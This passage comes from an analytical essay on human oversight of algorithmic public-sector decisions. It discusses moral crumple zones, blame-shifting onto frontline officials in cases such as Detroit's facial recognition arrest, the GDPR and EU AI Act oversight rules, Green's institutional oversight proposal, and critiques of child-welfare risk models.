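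The Austrian case supports only half of Green's argument. The agency promoted the system and pointed to its staff when challenged, but Green does not describe a failure for which an adviser took the blame. His example of that comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. All three companies that had produced the system blamed the officers' investigation. The police chief later said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline.

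Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But he holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they introduced the system in the U.S. city with the largest share of Black residents, despite considerable opposition and the system's known low accuracy on Black faces. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

That figure counts against both the officers and their chief. Anyone who knew it had a strong reason to look for other evidence before making an arrest, so if the officers knew it, the criticism of their investigation is fair. The chief did know it, and had an equally strong reason to make sure that nobody could be arrested on a match alone. The detective's immediate superior was disciplined too, but the people who had chosen the system were not.

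Green claims more broadly that human-oversight policies shift blame from leaders to staff. His survey of these policies shows what governments expect of human reviewers, but not whom they punish when something goes wrong. His evidence on that comes mainly from Detroit. He also argues, less convincingly, that oversight would make leaders less accountable even if it worked. If staff reliably caught a system's errors, the leaders would have set up a safe process, and there would be much less harm for anyone to answer for.

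### When nobody deserves the blame

A moral crumple zone is different from a responsibility gap, which is a harm that nobody can fairly be blamed for. Suppose a model learns a misleading pattern from old records and someone is hurt as a result. The developers tested the model carefully and could not reasonably have foreseen the error, the agency had no warning, and the official had no way to notice. Porter and colleagues note that such cases are harder to judge when a system learns from data, because no one gave it complete instructions.

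In a responsibility gap, no one deserves punishment, even further up the hierarchy. The victim may still deserve compensation, which an agency can pay without proving that anyone was at fault. In the typical moral crumple zone, other people do deserve blame, and the official takes their share of it.

Cooper and colleagues warn of a growing number of harms "for which no one answers". Sometimes people don't know who was at fault, and sometimes they are avoiding the question, and the two can look alike from outside. A machine-learning system may include data, software and ready-made models from several organizations, which makes a mistake hard to trace. But Cooper and colleagues treat tracing it as a technical problem that people can address. In Ruth's case, it might take weeks to find out who made the assumption about payroll sources, but somebody did make it and somebody could have tested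 it.

The official is easy to find because their name is on the decision, even while no one knows who else was at fault. Elish writes that operators "absorb" responsibility when nobody else is clearly accountable. Porter and colleagues describe a legal version of this, the "liability sink", which arises partly because the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue. An official can therefore take the blame even in a true responsibility gap, where the blame belongs to nobody.

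People can also make the opposite mistake and blame the computer. Cooper and colleagues cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who compared this to blaming a bullet for a shooting. A bullet causes the injury but has no intentions. An official who says "the computer decided" may be describing a real lack of control or making an excuse.

### A test for individual cases

Telling these situations apart requires facts about what the official could have done. A good starting point is Porter and colleagues' two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a standard of care. Porter and colleagues add that the tasks in a job should be achievable with the support available and should not conflict with the person's other duties.

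For an official who approves scores, these conditions are authority, information, time and freedom from penalty. A moral crumple zone, in Elish's sense, also requires that somebody has actually misplaced the blame.

| Condition | Question | Imran's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Could the official have changed the result in practice? | Yes, if his supervisor agreed |
| Information | Did the official have, or could they easily have found, evidence that the result was wrong? | No, the screen did not show the two payroll records |
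| Time | Was there enough time to find and consider that evidence? | Probably not, at twelve minutes per file |
| Freedom from penalty | Could the official disagree without suffering for it? | Doubtful, because overrides took extra work and he had forty files a day to clear |
| Actual blame | Who faced consequences, and who did not? | Imran received a warning, and the agency renewed the vendor's contract |

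Imran is a clear case of a moral crumple zone. He had authority but little else, and only he faced consequences. If he had read the employer's letter, a warning would be reasonable, but the agency would still be wrong to stop there.

Most answers will be matters of degree. An Allegheny County supervisor, for example, can close a high-risk report but has to justify this in writing and cannot see which records produced the label. This makes unfair blame possible, but to show that it has happened, a critic would need a case in which the county or the public blamed a supervisor for an error that the supervisor had little chance of catching.

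Who seems to take the blame also depends on the date and the source. Someone reading American news reports about Flight 447 in 2012 would have concluded that the pilots were taking the blame, while someone reading only the 2026 verdict would conclude that the companies were. Blame in the press can do lasting damage even if no court or employer punishes the person.

### Officials who really are negligent

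Some officials do their jobs badly, and an agency has to be able to say so. The concept of a moral crumple zone would be useless if it excused every official who works with a computer. Somebody else has always contributed to the outcome, so a careless official could always blame a designer or a manager.

A fatal crash in Arizona shows that real negligence and misplaced blame can occur together. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road with her bicycle. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking down just before the impact. Police said she had been streaming a television show. Elish reports that the city's police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the car's software had failed to recognize Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber's system had also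 disabled the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time.

Porter and colleagues say that the Uber driver had "certainly been acting negligently". She had the authority to brake and could have seen the road had she been watching. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, but Uber never faced charges, even though its engineering failures were well documented. The driver deserved blame for not watching the road, but not for the software or the disabled brakes. Uber had also given her a job that people are known to do badly. Google decided it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a driver in an emergency, and changed the focus of its own self-driving program.

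The safety driver's case was unusual because video showed what she was doing. When an official approves a bad score, the records may show only that they clicked a button. One way to judge the official is to ask what other trained staff would have done with the same file in the same time. If most would have noticed the error, the official was probably careless, but if most would have approved it too, punishing one official will not prevent the next mistake.

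An agency can check this by giving the file to several other officers without telling them what happened. The conditions have to be realistic, because a reviewer with a free afternoon and the complete file can show that Ruth's score was wrong, but not that Imran should have known.

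## The argument for requiring a human decision-maker

Imran failed to help Ruth because he had too little time and information. If the agency had removed him from the process, Ruth would have had the same suspension and nobody to call about it. Defenders of human-review rules argue that a government owes anyone facing a serious decision a person who can listen to them, judge their case and change the result, even if a computer would be more accurate on average.

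### Facts missing from the records

A risk score can use only facts that somebody has recorded in a form the system can read. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) models a public employment service whose algorithm recommends training or other support. The algorithm receives some of a job seeker's features, such as age, education and previous jobs. The adviser who makes the final decision may know other relevant facts, perhaps from an interview, and can use them to improve on the recommendation. But the adviser may also notice the person's race or gender, which the agency may have deliberately kept out of the algorithm, and let it influence the decision.

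*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives the example of a student who keeps failing exams. A teacher who talks to the student may learn that the student has a learning disability or cares for younger siblings at home, and can offer more time or a different kind of test. A system that has only the grades would treat this student like any other who had failed.

Officials can also forgive mistakes. Ranchordás (2022) points out in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* that people often make mistakes on benefit applications and tax returns because the language is complex and the deadlines are short. An experienced officer may recognize an honest error and ask about it before stopping a payment.

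The argument for requiring a human decision-maker depends on the official having contact with the person or evidence from outside the system. An Allegheny County screener talks to the caller and can ask questions. Imran had only a screen that showed less information than the software had used, so he had nothing to add.

### Individual justice

Some defenders of human judgment would still want a human decision-maker even if the records were better. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can provide individual justice, which requires assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalizing from them. A statistical score generalizes from earlier cases. If Ruth's 87 came from a statistical model, it would mean that many people with records like hers had turned out to have undeclared income. With more data, the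 vendor could compare her with a smaller and more similar group, but the score would still describe the group.

Officials also generalize, and the Dutch department head who judged a student's finances by a car used a cruder generalization than most risk models do. Defenders of requiring a human decision-maker reply that a person can drop a generalization after learning something about the case. Even if officials can do this, the agency still has to give them a reason and an opportunity to do it.

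Binns also recognizes that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and that agencies may apply human judgment unevenly. If officers look closely only at cases where the claimant complains, for example, individual justice will go mostly to people who know how to complain.

A related argument comes from criminal law. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, as a juror could one day be a defendant. It suggests that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. The later *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that mercy comes more easily to people who could be judged themselves, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle.

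This argument fits juries better than public agencies. A benefits officer may never have needed benefits, and usually has less freedom than a jury to make an exception to a rule. The argument is stronger for child-abuse hotlines, where a screener who is also a parent can imagine being reported.

### Someone who can answer

People may also want a human decision-maker so that someone hears their side. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* describes the human encounter as essential to feeling heard, and credits officials' discretion with adding common sense and preventing gross miscarriages of justice. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who reads European data protection law as creating "a right to an opportunity to be heard."

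Corrêa and colleagues also argue that if a person oversees the system, somebody can be held legally liable for an unfair result. A computer cannot compensate a victim, and the threat of a penalty does not deter it.

This is very close to what worries Elish. The need to hold someone liable does not show that the nearest official deserves the blame. Defenders of the requirement can avoid the problem by separating the power to correct a decision from the blame for it. Imran could give Ruth the explanation and the rent money she needs if he had the records and the authority, while the agency answered to the tribunal for the suspension. Ruth's claim to a human decision-maker does not require the agency to give Imran a warning.

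Some people who value human contact would still let a computer make the decision. *Empathy in an Automated State*, published in The Regulatory Review, proposes a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision, and imagines new jobs for "empathy workers". *Building Empathy Into an Automated State* (2024), in the same publication, argues that hearings may be a poor way to reach accurate outcomes, but that people will remain good at listening.

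This proposal would protect staff from blame for decisions they did not make. But a sympathetic listener who cannot restore Ruth's payments is little use to her. The listener would at least need the power to send her case to someone who can.

### Reviewers who undo the policy

Giving reviewers real power has a drawback. In the employment-service model, politicians or agency leaders choose an algorithm to achieve a social goal that the advisers who review its recommendations may not share. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that if advisers can change any recommendation, the leaders no longer control the overall result.

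Limiting the number of changes does not fully solve this. Suppose an algorithm recommends 100 of 1,000 job seekers for training, and advisers may change the recommendation for 5 percent of the job seekers, or 50 people. Giving one person's place to someone else takes two changes, so advisers could reassign 25 of the 100 places, perhaps away from the group the leaders wanted to help.

Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that leaders could plan for the worst case by choosing the algorithm A* that satisfies:

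A* = arg max_A min_{π ∈ Π(A)} F(π)

Here Π(A) contains every pattern of final decisions that advisers could produce when the algorithm is A, and F measures how well a pattern serves the leaders' goals. The leaders find the worst pattern in Π(A) for each algorithm, then choose the algorithm whose worst pattern is best.

This may be too pessimistic, since most advisers are not trying to defeat the policy. Boston's housing staff did defeat a policy, though, to help applicants they favored. An agency cannot easily let officers forgive problems with Ruth's paperwork without also giving them some room to play favorites. But it can explain its goals to them and check their reasons for overrides.

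### Three kinds of rule

The arguments for requiring a human decision-maker support different kinds of review, and governments have rarely been clear about which kind they want. Huq (2020) observed in *A Right to a Human Decision* that European law had adopted such a right and American law was moving the same way, but that no jurisdiction had defined it precisely. Green sorted the 41 policy documents in his study into three types by their central requirement.

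| Central requirement | Number | Kinds of document |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | All proposed or passed laws |
| Human discretion over the result | 14 | 1 law, 3 guidance documents, 10 documents about American risk scores |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 proposed or passed laws, 5 guidance documents |

Laws of the first type restrict decisions made without human involvement, or give some protection to the people affected. Twelve of them include a right to request human intervention afterward. Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, who may not know they have the right. Ruth, for example, could miss her rent before a review was decided in her favor.

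Documents of the second type emphasize that officials may disagree with the algorithm. They include two American court rulings, from Indiana in 2010 and Wisconsin in 2016, that allowed judges to consider risk scores when sentencing. Both courts relied on the judge's discretion over how much weight to give the score. This makes whoever uses a bad score responsible for it. The same approach is harder to justify for a benefits officer like Imran, who has less independence than a judge and usually less time.

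The third type responds to the worry that a reviewer may be there only for show. The documents do not define "meaningful", but Green finds three common elements. Reviewers should have the competence and authority to override the system, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information without depending on its output.

The documents Green counted are not a representative sample of the world's laws. He deliberately looked for ones about controversial American risk scores, including Allegheny County's, and these make up most of the second type. He also published before the European Union passed its AI Act.

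### Who carries the duty today

The main European, British and Canadian rules place their duties on organizations, and none requires an individual reviewer to catch a certain share of errors.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Who carries the duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Has applied since 2018 | The organization making the automated decision |
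| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | First apply in December 2027 | The vendor for design, the agency for staffing |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Passed in 2025 | The organization making the automated decision |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force | The federal department using the system |
| Recent U.S. state laws | Vary by state | Mainly the agency |

### The problem of the nominal reviewer

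GDPR Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that a national law authorizes. Where the GDPR permits such a decision, the person can generally ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

The word "solely" makes Article 22 easy for agencies to avoid. If Imran's click counts as human involvement, the article does not protect Ruth. Green argues that the rule may even encourage agencies to add a superficial reviewer. The rule also excludes most of the systems that people worry about, because officials already make the final decision in fields such as child welfare and criminal justice. Article 22's predecessor "remained a dead letter", according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence,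 and algorithmic decision-making*.

Regulators tried to close this gap through their interpretation of Article 22. European data protection authorities advised that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and Britain's regulator wrote that a decision still falls under Article 22 even if a human has "rubberstamped" it.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the woman could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA had made no formal decision and the lender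 could not explain how the score was calculated.

The ruling matters to frontline officials because it takes into account how much a score influences a decision, as well as whose name is on the decision. If an outside company supplied Ruth's score and officers almost always followed it, she could argue that the company had made an automated decision about her. Her argument would be weaker if officers regularly interviewed claimants and departed from the score. The Austrian court considered similar facts when it accepted the employment advisers as decision-makers.

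The United Kingdom has since written a similar test into law while allowing more automation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a token reviewer should not change the decision's legal status. A government minister can make regulations about what qualifies as meaningful.

But that status now has milder consequences. The Act permits most solely automated decisions, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains, but keeps the stricter limits for those based on sensitive information such as health data. For the others, the organization must inform the person and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British law therefore often guarantees a human reviewer only after the automated decision.

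### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duties, by contrast, apply to "high-risk" systems whether or not a person approves the result. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

The current design rules, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, require vendors to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it in any particular case. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For some biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the AI Act has no such rule for benefits scores.

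The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The agency must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. People affected by the system's decisions have a right to know that the agency is using it.

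A further provision, Article 86, gives people a right to an explanation from the agency when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. Imran's click would not cancel this right, because Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, similarly lets people ask for the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them.

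Articles 14 and 26 did not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, sets the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. The European standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems was out, according to an updated version of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

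Agencies with older systems may have even longer to comply. A high-risk system already on the market before the new start date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An agency that introduces a benefits score in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before these articles apply to it.

Vendors and agencies already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the omnibus specifies that they do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy".

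### Canada and the United States

Canada's directive comes closest to a simple requirement for a human decision. The 2021 version that Green quotes requires departments to include "specific human intervention points" in federal decisions with a high or very high impact, and to have a person make the final decision. This rules out full automation for these decisions, but a person who clicks through forty files a day could still formally be making the final decision.

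American policy is more scattered. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence relies on a human in the loop, but critics say the framework avoids the question of who is responsible for the structures behind a decision. Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana have been building stronger rules for their own agencies. Across these states, the measures include lists of the AI systems in use, impact assessments, central oversight and requirements for human review. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that involve facial recognition.

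### How much support is enough

The newer rules address the objection about nominal reviewers better than Article 22 does alone. An agency that gave Imran twelve minutes and hid the payroll records would struggle to show that he had the "necessary support", and the vendor would struggle to show that he could interpret the score. Under the AI Act, the agency and the vendor would be responsible for those failures.

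However, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time for a review, and Article 26 leaves agencies free to organize their own staff and resources. Corrêa and colleagues criticize the Act for not specifying how long oversight should last and for giving too little guidance on how organizations should arrange it. Spatola warns that governments may "confuse human presence with human judgment" and recommends testing whether officials can still detect errors after long exposure to a system. *Humans in the Loop* (2025), a guide to AI in public benefits from the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, notes a "dearth of research and guidance" on what good oversight looks like in practice. It recommends involving people in individual decisions and giving benefit recipients a say in how agencies use AI.

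The Act also does not settle who takes the blame inside the agency. It does not directly regulate liability, and Articles 14 and 26 do not stop an agency from disciplining a reviewer whom it failed to support. Even if a regulator found that Imran's agency had broken Article 26, his written warning could stay in his file.

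## The argument for holding agencies and vendors responsible

Even if Imran's agency withdrew his warning, its software would still treat two payroll sources as two jobs. Only the vendor can correct that assumption, and only the agency can change the cutoff, the default or the twelve minutes allowed per file. Because vendors and agencies have this power, some scholars conclude that those who design, buy or deploy a system should have to justify it before anyone uses it and answer for its errors afterward.

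Green also argues that if leaders have had to defend their decision to adopt a system, the debate after a failure can be about whether the agency should have used it at all, instead of whether an officer checked the file properly.

### Proof before use

Green proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight. First, an agency writes a report showing that the algorithm suits the decision and that any planned human review works. Then the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the report, and the agency cannot use the algorithm without its approval.

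The report begins with whether the decision should involve the algorithm. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate they became. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must pass tests on the specific task and predict something that people can measure reasonably well. Outsiders must also be able to inspect its code, training data and development process.

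| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |

Screening reports of child abuse takes a lot of discretion, so under this scheme the decision could never rest on a score alone. A screener could use a score only if research had shown that it improved screeners' decisions. Checking whether Ruth has a second job takes much less discretion, and a well-tested system might do it with almost no human help. The vendor's system would fail because nobody had tested its assumption about payroll.

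The agency must also show that its staff can do the reviewing. Green suggests starting with quick, cheap experiments with members of the public to find out where people and the algorithm work badly together and to test remedies, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. The next experiments use practitioners. The agency may adopt the system only if the results suggest that decisions will improve, and it must keep monitoring its staff's decisions afterwards. Green would assume that human review is likely to be ineffective until an agency proves otherwise.

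Imran's agency could have run a small version of this test in a week, with twenty officers and some wrongful suspensions like Ruth's. If nearly all the officers had approved the suspensions, the agency would have known before the launch that sign-off did little to protect claimants. It would also have been awkward for the agency to discipline Imran for a mistake it had seen his colleagues make.

A laboratory test can still make officers look like better reviewers than they are, because they know they are being studied and have no backlog. Monitoring after launch is therefore at least as important as the experiments.

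Green models the second stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments that want to use a surveillance technology must give the city council a public report on its uses and effects. The council discusses the report at an open meeting and can refuse permission. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes its proposal, takes public comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

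The proposal puts a heavy burden of proof on new tools and none on existing practice. As Dare and Gambrill argued about Allegheny County's tool, refusing a more accurate model also needs an ethical defense. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform itself in other ways. This is true, but rejecting a useful score does not automatically give a hotline more screeners.

### A defined job for the reviewer

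Green would make agencies prove that human review works, while three American legal scholars, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), ask what it is supposed to achieve. Their law review article *Humans in the Loop*, which shares its title with the later guide to AI in public benefits, describes a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", short for "men are better at, machines are better at". Policymakers add a person to do well what an algorithm does badly and expect to get the best of both, but the combination has problems of its own, such as a reviewer who stops paying attention.

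The authors disagree about how good algorithms are, so their argument does not depend on distrusting algorithms. They want lawmakers to specify the reviewer's job, which might be to correct errors, explain decisions, treat people with dignity or slow the process down. Some reviewers are there only to protect jobs, or to give the impression that somebody has dealt with the risks.

Each job requires different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a decision only needs to understand it. A third job is to be what Elish and Tim Hwang called a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame, and for that "mere powerless presence" may be enough. Imran's agency hid the payroll records from him, so his actual job was closer to taking the blame, though the agency would presumably say he was there to correct errors.

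Few agencies would admit to employing a reviewer to absorb blame. Crootof and colleagues suggest rewarding agencies with lighter regulation if they define the reviewer's job accurately. Agencies that refuse to define the job, or misdescribe it, could face fines, or courts could presume that they acted in bad faith.

They also want regulators to govern the person and the machine as one system, as American railroad regulators already do. Companies that design automatic train-stopping equipment must allow for an operator's imperfect memory and limited ability to process information. The equipment must warn the operator early enough to act, and show what it has done and why. The rules limit the display to seven colors. Companies must also write down their assumptions about how people will perform, so that someone can check them later.

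A similar rule for benefits software would have required the vendor to state its assumption that an officer could spot a false alarm in twelve minutes. But regulation this detailed is expensive, and Crootof and colleagues accept that it may be harder to justify where lives are not at stake. The case for it is therefore stronger in child protection than in most benefits work. Errors in child protection are also harder to see than errors on a railroad, because it is obvious when a train fails to stop but not when an agency should have left a family alone.

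Other legal scholarship supports this argument. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, argued that policymakers should treat people and machines as interdependent. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that British and EU law focuses on certain arrangements for human involvement that may not achieve their aims. It recommends assigning responsibility according to what each arrangement allows the person to do, because failures are often outside that person's control.

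### Impact assessments and public registers

Governments have already adopted milder versions of these ideas. In an impact assessment, an agency or vendor examines a system's likely effects, usually before anyone uses it. Green found that several policies required one, including Canada's directive and Washington State's facial recognition law. These assessments covered accuracy and fairness, but none of the policies required agencies to test in advance how well people would work with the algorithm or to get public approval. The EU's requirements for benefits systems do not apply until December 2027.

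A public register lists the systems that agencies use. In Britain's, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, each record describes how a tool works, its risks and its human oversight. Ian Murray, a technology minister, told Parliament in November 2025 that the standard had been mandatory for all departments and their associated public bodies since February 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

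The government was slow to publish records. It had published just over 50 by May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Six months later, Murray gave the total as "over 36", so the minister seems to have had an outdated count. The total has since reached 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, which also reports that departments met a commitment to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the eligible tools they had identified. That commitment did not cover their associated public bodies.

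A record would help someone like Ruth, because her lawyer could find out that the system existed and what the agency had promised about human review. But an agency can describe human review much more easily than it can show that the review works. In September 2026, the campaign organization Open Rights Group still called the British public sector's adoption of AI opaque and unaccountable in *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*.

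Australia has required most federal agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many agencies' statements were hard to find or not very informative. The researchers also found no statement for 30 government bodies that the policy might cover.

According to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, the department's January 2026 statement named a chief AI officer and promised that a person would check every AI output before anyone acted on it. The statement also said that the department did not use AI for activities that significantly affect individuals. Most of the government's other requirements were still "in development", with deadlines running to December 2026. The department therefore promised human checking before it had many of the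 measures for holding its leaders to account.

This record supports the objection that agencies may treat approval under Green's plan as a formality. A city councillor with a 200-page technical report and a full agenda is in a position rather like Imran's. If the councillor approves a bad system, the agency can say that the council agreed to it, and the plan will only have moved the sign-off from frontline officials to the council.

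But a council has some advantages over Imran. It makes one decision about a whole system, while he has to decide forty files a day. It can postpone the vote, hear from critics and demand the results of the experiments with staff. An elected body also has the authority to refuse, which a register does not have. Green calls robust public participation an "open challenge". His plan would probably work best where the agency has to produce test results that an outside expert can check, since a council can approve a vague promise without learning anything.

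### Contracts and lawsuits

An agency has the most power over a vendor before it signs the contract. It can insist that the vendor share test results, give independent auditors access, correct errors by a deadline and pay part of the cost when the software is wrong. In Ruth's case, a term requiring the vendor to disclose its assumptions might have been enough.

Vendors have reasons to resist being held responsible. Cooper and colleagues describe an industry that claims strong ownership of its products while disclaiming liability for them, and that refuses outside audits, citing trade secrets. In Britain, Murray said, suppliers must provide enough information for the public register, though there are exemptions for commercially sensitive material. The British government has been slower to change how it buys AI. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarizes a letter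 to Parliament's spending watchdog in which the technology department postponed most of its deadlines for improving the use of AI in government and acknowledged that procurement was complicated.

A good contract would not let Ruth sue the vendor. As Porter and colleagues explain, companies generally owe contractual duties only to the other party, which here is the agency. Ruth would probably have to claim negligence and show that the vendor owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and that the duty covered losses of that kind. This is a lot to prove against a company she has never dealt with. People have sued vendors, notably Michigan residents who were wrongly accused of benefit fraud and took the companies behind the software to court.

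Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz argued in *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019) for treating the AI systems themselves as state actors under American constitutional law. A state actor has the same constitutional duties as a public agency, including due process, so a vendor could not avoid them by being a private company.

Cooper and colleagues favor strict liability, under which a company or agency pays for certain harms even if nobody proves it was careless. They would impose it on those best able to prevent the harm, which would give them a reason to take extraordinary care. They argue that victims are now left to bear the harm as "bad luck". Under strict liability, Ruth would have less need to find out who in the company wrote the payroll rule.

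### Many hands at the top

The problem of many hands also arises among agencies and vendors. Inside a vendor, several teams may each write part of a program, and no one may be responsible for the whole. An agency head can say that the vendor vouched for the system, and the vendor can say that the agency chose the cutoff. Moving responsibility from frontline officials to agencies and vendors could therefore spread it so thinly that nobody feels responsible.

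Under Porter and colleagues' test, a factor is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The payroll assumption, the cutoff of 80, the automatic suspension and Imran's failure to override it were together enough to stop Ruth's payments. Without the payroll assumption, the other conditions would not have stopped them, so the assumption was a cause. The cutoff was a cause for the same reason, and finding an additional cause does not diminish the others.

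An investigator can use this test to identify contributors, but also has to know what each person's job was to decide who deserves blame. Porter and colleagues suggest naming the institution first when it is unclear which individual made a choice. Cooper and colleagues recommend auditing each stage of development separately, so that a later investigator can see where an error entered.

Strict liability also deals with the problem of many hands, but it can compensate victims without making any official accountable. Cooper and colleagues distinguish being liable, which means compensating a victim, from being accountable, which means stepping forward to answer for the harm. A public agency pays compensation out of taxpayers' money, and the director who approved the system may hardly notice. Green's written justification would help here because it records who wanted the system and what they knew,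 and the record would still exist after they had moved to another job.

Naming one senior person as responsible is simpler, but it only works if that person has real power. A chief AI officer who cannot cancel a contract or reduce caseloads could also become a moral crumple zone.

### Protecting staff who followed procedure

An indemnity is an employer's promise to cover the legal costs and damages an employee would otherwise have to pay. Courts in common-law countries can already hold an employer liable for its employees' wrongs, which Porter and colleagues call vicarious liability. An indemnity goes further by protecting the employee's own money if someone sues them personally.

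Neither would have helped Imran, because nobody sued him. He would have needed a rule about discipline, such as a ban on punishing staff for missing an error that the agency had never shown staff could catch. Green comes close to proposing this. He would not make staff "completely immune", but he would judge them more leniently if the agency should not have been using the algorithm, or if nobody could reasonably have expected them to review it as planned.

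Complete immunity could make officials careless, because an officer who can never get into trouble has less reason to open the file. A conditional rule avoids most of this danger. It would protect Imran because his screen showed no sign of an error, but it would not protect him if he had read the employer's letter and approved the suspension anyway.

A rule that protects staff for "following procedure" may protect only those who accept the default. An officer who overrides a score would then take a personal risk that their colleagues avoid. The protection should therefore also cover an override made for a good reason, even if it turns out badly. For example, if an Allegheny County supervisor gives a sensible written reason for closing a high-risk report and the child later comes to harm, the county could treat that reason as the supervisor's defense.

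## The argument for not using the tools: child-welfare models that were halted

Some critics of child-welfare models think risk scores are not worth having, even with better tests, contracts and protections for staff. They object to the records used to produce the scores and to the choice of what to predict, and they think even a well-supported screener cannot fix either problem. Governments in New Zealand, the United States and England have dropped such models, though not always for these reasons.

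### The case for refusal

Government records contain more about poor families than about rich ones. If two fathers get treatment for drinking too much, one at a public clinic and the other from a private therapist, a model built on these records can raise the first family's score but has no information about the second father's drinking. Bruce Noel, who oversees Allegheny County's screeners, told the Associated Press that the people in the county's data would get higher scores than "white middle class folks", who have less contact with public systems.

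Child-protection records also miss the maltreatment that nobody reported. Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician at the University of Otago, reviewed a proposed study of New Zealand's model in 2014. According to McLean's *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*, he argued that the model would at best confirm what the child-protection agency already believed, including its biases, and might draw attention away from communities that could hide abuse or fight the agency. He wanted the government to deal with causes of abuse such as poverty, and called the project largely an "excuse for inaction".

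Most of these models, like Allegheny County's, also predict what officials do. If officials treat poor families more harshly, a model can predict that treatment accurately and appear to work well.

Critics conclude that a supervisor's sign-off cannot solve these problems. A supervisor who knows about the bias can give less weight to the first father's treatment, but nothing in the second father's file would make them worry about his children.

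This argument goes slightly too far, because reviewers can correct part of the racial disparity in the scores, at least among families whom somebody has reported. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University calculated that, among children reported for neglect, Allegheny County's early scores would have marked 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children for a "mandatory" investigation. They also found that staff reduced this disparity. Kath Xu, a lawyer at the ACLU, replied by asking whether the tool is the best use of more than a million dollars if screeners disagree with it and racial disparities stay about the same.

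### New Zealand's newborns

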